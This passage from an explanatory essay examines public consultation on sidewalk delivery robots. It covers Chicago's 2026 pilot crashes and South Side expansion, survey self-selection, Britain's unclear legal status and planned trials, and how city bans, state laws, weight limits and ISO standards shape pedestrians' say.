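The companies' main argument is that robots replace cars. Serve told Axios that cars handle about 90% of last-mile deliveries, the final trip to the customer. Vignesh Ram of Serve also pointed out that a robot has about 1/3,000th of a car's kinetic energy (Jordan, 2025, *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*). A collision with a robot is therefore far less likely to kill someone. Serve's Chicago fleet manager, Alex Nelson, asks people who want no robots whether they would accept the same burrito arriving in a car or truck (WBEZ Chicago, 2026, *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots*).

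This is a fair question, and a survey that asks only about robots leaves it out. The answer depends on who would otherwise have made the delivery. Serve's robots travel no more than a mile and a half, a distance that suits a bicycle. A robot that replaces a cyclist takes no car off the road and puts another obstacle on the sidewalk. The city set out in 2022 to learn whether robots replace vehicle trips, and an estimate would be more useful to residents than either side's slogans.

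Even if the robots replace cars, the benefits and burdens may fall on different people. A cyclist may be safer with fewer delivery cars, while a person using a walker on a narrow sidewalk has one more thing to get past. Kinetic energy also has little to do with obstruction, which was the most common complaint.

The companies make an economic case too. Coco says that robots lower delivery costs and help restaurants at busy times. Serve says that robots free human couriers for more valuable orders and create jobs in maintenance and remote assistance. A dispatcher at Cut Cats, a Chicago bicycle courier firm, said that robots hadn't hurt its business so far but might if more restaurants switched to delivery apps with their own robots. His comments appear in the Chicago Sun-Times' *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026).

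### Chicago from March to December 2026

On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter. Two days later, a Coco robot hit another shelter, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Coco said this was its first collision with such a structure in more than a million miles of deliveries. The city held both companies responsible for the cost of repairs.

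Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what worked and what needed to improve. Better Streets Chicago, a pedestrian group, said the robots should be "sent packing". Both had seen the same crashes, but they disagreed about what the pilot was for. If the city had said in advance how many crashes would end the pilot, residents could have judged who was right.

Serve was meanwhile preparing to enter the South Side, where neither company had operated. On 2 June it held an event at a restaurant with Will Hall, the 6th Ward's alderman. Serve Robotics' *“Free Lunch on the Robots” Comes to Chicago’s 6th Ward* reports that nearly 100 people came to see the robots, ask questions and eat free meals that Serve had bought from local restaurants. A South Side artist had designed the decoration on one robot.

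Hall said that new technology had too often skipped the South Side or reached it as an afterthought, and that this pilot would come "on our terms". Residents of a neglected area may reasonably resent being left out of a service as well as having it imposed on them. Serve's account includes a promise to listen, but it doesn't report a vote, a survey or any change that residents asked for. A free lunch is also a poor way to find out who objects.

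At the end of August, a runner filmed Coco robots crowding a Chicago sidewalk. The company blamed a deployment error that had made several reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). In October, two class-action lawsuits accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, such as face scans that can identify a person (CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026)). If the plaintiffs win, the companies may have to change what their robots record, even if most residents don't mind.

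By early December, Serve was delivering in Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, an area with more than 48,000 residents (CBS News, *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*, 2026). In one year, one alderman had kept the robots from spreading in his ward and another had helped bring them to the South Side, but neither had responses from a representative sample of residents.

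### Turning complaints into permit conditions

Chicagoans have said a good deal about how the robots behave, but mostly in complaints, while the 1st Ward survey and the aldermen's decisions were about whether the robots should expand. The city could use the complaints to write questions about conduct, and then put the answers into the permits. Some examples:

| Complaint | Question for residents | Possible permit condition |
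|---|---|---|
| Robots stop in the middle of sidewalks and crosswalks | Where may a robot wait, and for how long? | A maximum waiting time, and no waiting in crosswalks |
| Several robots wait outside one restaurant | How many may wait on a block? | A limit for each block, shared by all companies |
| Headlights shine at people on the sidewalk | How bright is too bright for a child or someone in a wheelchair? | A brightness limit, measured at their eye level |
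| Cameras record all the time | Which recordings may a company keep, and why? | A date for deleting footage that shows no incident |

Some conditions require engineering knowledge as well as the public's preferences. A resident can say that a robot shouldn't wait in a crosswalk, but an engineer has to work out what it should do if the ramp on the far side is blocked. Someone also has to check that robots stay within the limits. If a city relies on the company to report how long its robots wait, it will learn only what the company measures.

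A new condition can help even people who opposed permitting the robots. Someone east of Wood Street who wanted the robots gone would at least benefit from a rule that kept them out of the way. Opponents may hesitate to propose such rules, though, because good rules make the robots easier to accept. The city could avoid this problem by telling respondents that it will count their answers on conduct separately from their answers on permission.

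### Britain's robots without a law of their own

Chicago's council passed an ordinance before the robots arrived, but Britain has let companies put robots on sidewalks without a law written for them. Hendy (2025), the minister for rail, told a member of the House of Lords that the robots probably count as mechanically propelled vehicles. He said that robots intended or adapted for use on roads are probably also motor vehicles, so motor vehicle laws would apply to them even on the sidewalk, but that no court had tested the question.

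In June 2026, the walking charity Living Streets wrote to the transport secretary asking for a clear answer. Its letter, *Delivery robots on UK pavements, the legal framework* (2026), lists six places where robots operate, including Sheffield, Leeds and Milton Keynes. The charity points out that the Highways Act of 1835 bans driving carriages on footways and that no British law defines a delivery robot.

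Without a permit system, residents have no obvious time to object. According to the letter, Starship installed a base for its robots at a scout hut in Sheffield without telling residents, councillors or the council's planning and transport officers. The council's electoral manager found it by accident while checking whether the hut was accessible enough to be a polling station. The council then opened a planning investigation, but this concerned the use of a building, so it was at best an indirect way to decide whether robots should share the pavement.

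The letter launched Pavement Overload, a campaign for the government to consider dropping the robots from its plans for legislation. In the campaign's statement, Living Streets' *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* (2026), Navi Sunnia of the disability organisation Transport for All warns that robots can move into a disabled person's path, stop without warning or leave too little room to pass. Neither the letter nor the statement cites an opinion poll. They are evidence of what pedestrian and disability organisations fear, which matters for setting minimum standards, but not of how many people in Britain oppose the robots.

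Starship Technologies has promised to build a new fleet in Britain and create 555 jobs by 2035 if the government clarifies the law. Its *Consultation findings* reports that 420 people commented on the company's trial in two areas of Leeds between November 2022 and March 2023. Most of the feedback was positive, and the city council extended the trial.

A survey of about 500 volunteers helped to keep robots out of most of a Chicago ward, while a survey of 420 volunteers helped to keep them operating in part of Leeds. People in Leeds may have had better experiences with robots, but much of the difference could come from who heard about each survey and what they had just been discussing. A politician's office sent out the Chicago survey after a meeting full of critical questions, whereas a robot company collected the answers in Leeds. Respondents selected themselves in both surveys, so anyone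 who dismisses one result for that reason should dismiss the other too.

### Britain's planned trials and the promise to consult

In July 2026, an MP asked what the government had done to assess the robots' effects on disabled people, including wheelchair users and people with guide dogs. The Department for Transport replied in *Delivery Services* (2026) that it intended to hold trials using powers it was seeking through the Regulating for Growth Bill. It promised that no permanent regulations would take effect without detailed public consultation. It cited no existing assessment, but said a key part of the trial would be learning how the robots affect pedestrians, especially the most vulnerable.

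The charity Living Streets had already objected to consulting the public only after companies are operating and lobbying. It argues that such a consultation may simply approve what is already there. It cites academic research on California, where it says Starship's early presence let the company shape state permit laws around its own robots.

One reason to consult the public late is that people who have lived with the robots for some months can say more about them than people who have only seen pictures, and can report problems that nobody predicted. But refusing the robots at that point would take a service away from its customers and jobs away from its staff. Refusal is easier after an early consultation, though the respondents are less informed.

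The government could consult the public both before the trials and before making permanent rules, though it has promised only the second. Before the trials, it could ask people which pavements are too narrow, what would count as failure and who should have the power to stop a trial. In the later consultation, it could then compare the results with the limits people had set.

The government should also ask how pavement robots should behave. If it asks only whether to legalise them, a wheelchair user who would accept them on wide pavements has to choose between allowing them everywhere and banning them. Asking separately about minimum pavement width, speed and who gives way would produce answers that lawyers could turn into regulations. Officials should publish what they changed as a result, since the 2018 dialogue on self-driving vehicles had only a modest effect on policy.

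### City bans, state laws and technical standards

Some cities have been stricter than Chicago. San Francisco restricted delivery robots in 2017, and Toronto banned them from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021, according to CBS News. A city that restricts robots but still allows a few needs to know how people want them to behave, while a city that bans them doesn't need to ask for as long as the ban lasts.

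A city can also lose the power to decide. Under Pennsylvania's law, Pittsburgh couldn't have banned robots even if every resident had opposed them. Residents who want to influence such rules have to reach state legislators, probably before any robot has appeared on their street.

A numerical limit in a law can affect pedestrians as much as the decision to allow robots. In October 2025, a Washington, D.C., council committee held a hearing on raising the maximum weight of delivery robots from 90 pounds to 275, according to *Council hearing considers raising sidewalk delivery robot weight limit to 275 pounds* (2025), an AI-written summary of the meeting. At the same speed, a 275-pound robot has about three times the kinetic energy of a 90-pound one, and it would be much harder for a passer-by to lift out of the way. People who told a pollster they accepted delivery robots when the limit was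 90 pounds haven't necessarily accepted heavier ones.

Most people see even less of how technical standards are made. Expert committees at the International Organization for Standardization are developing ISO 4448 for public mobile robots, and national standards bodies vote on the drafts. A standard is usually voluntary, but a government can make it binding by requiring it in a law or permit. By then, the committee may already have settled how a robot should signal or how much space it should leave. A disability organisation with a member on a national committee could raise objections while the text is still easy to change. A city that plans to adopt the standard could test the draft rules with pedestrians on its own sidewalks and send the results to the committee.
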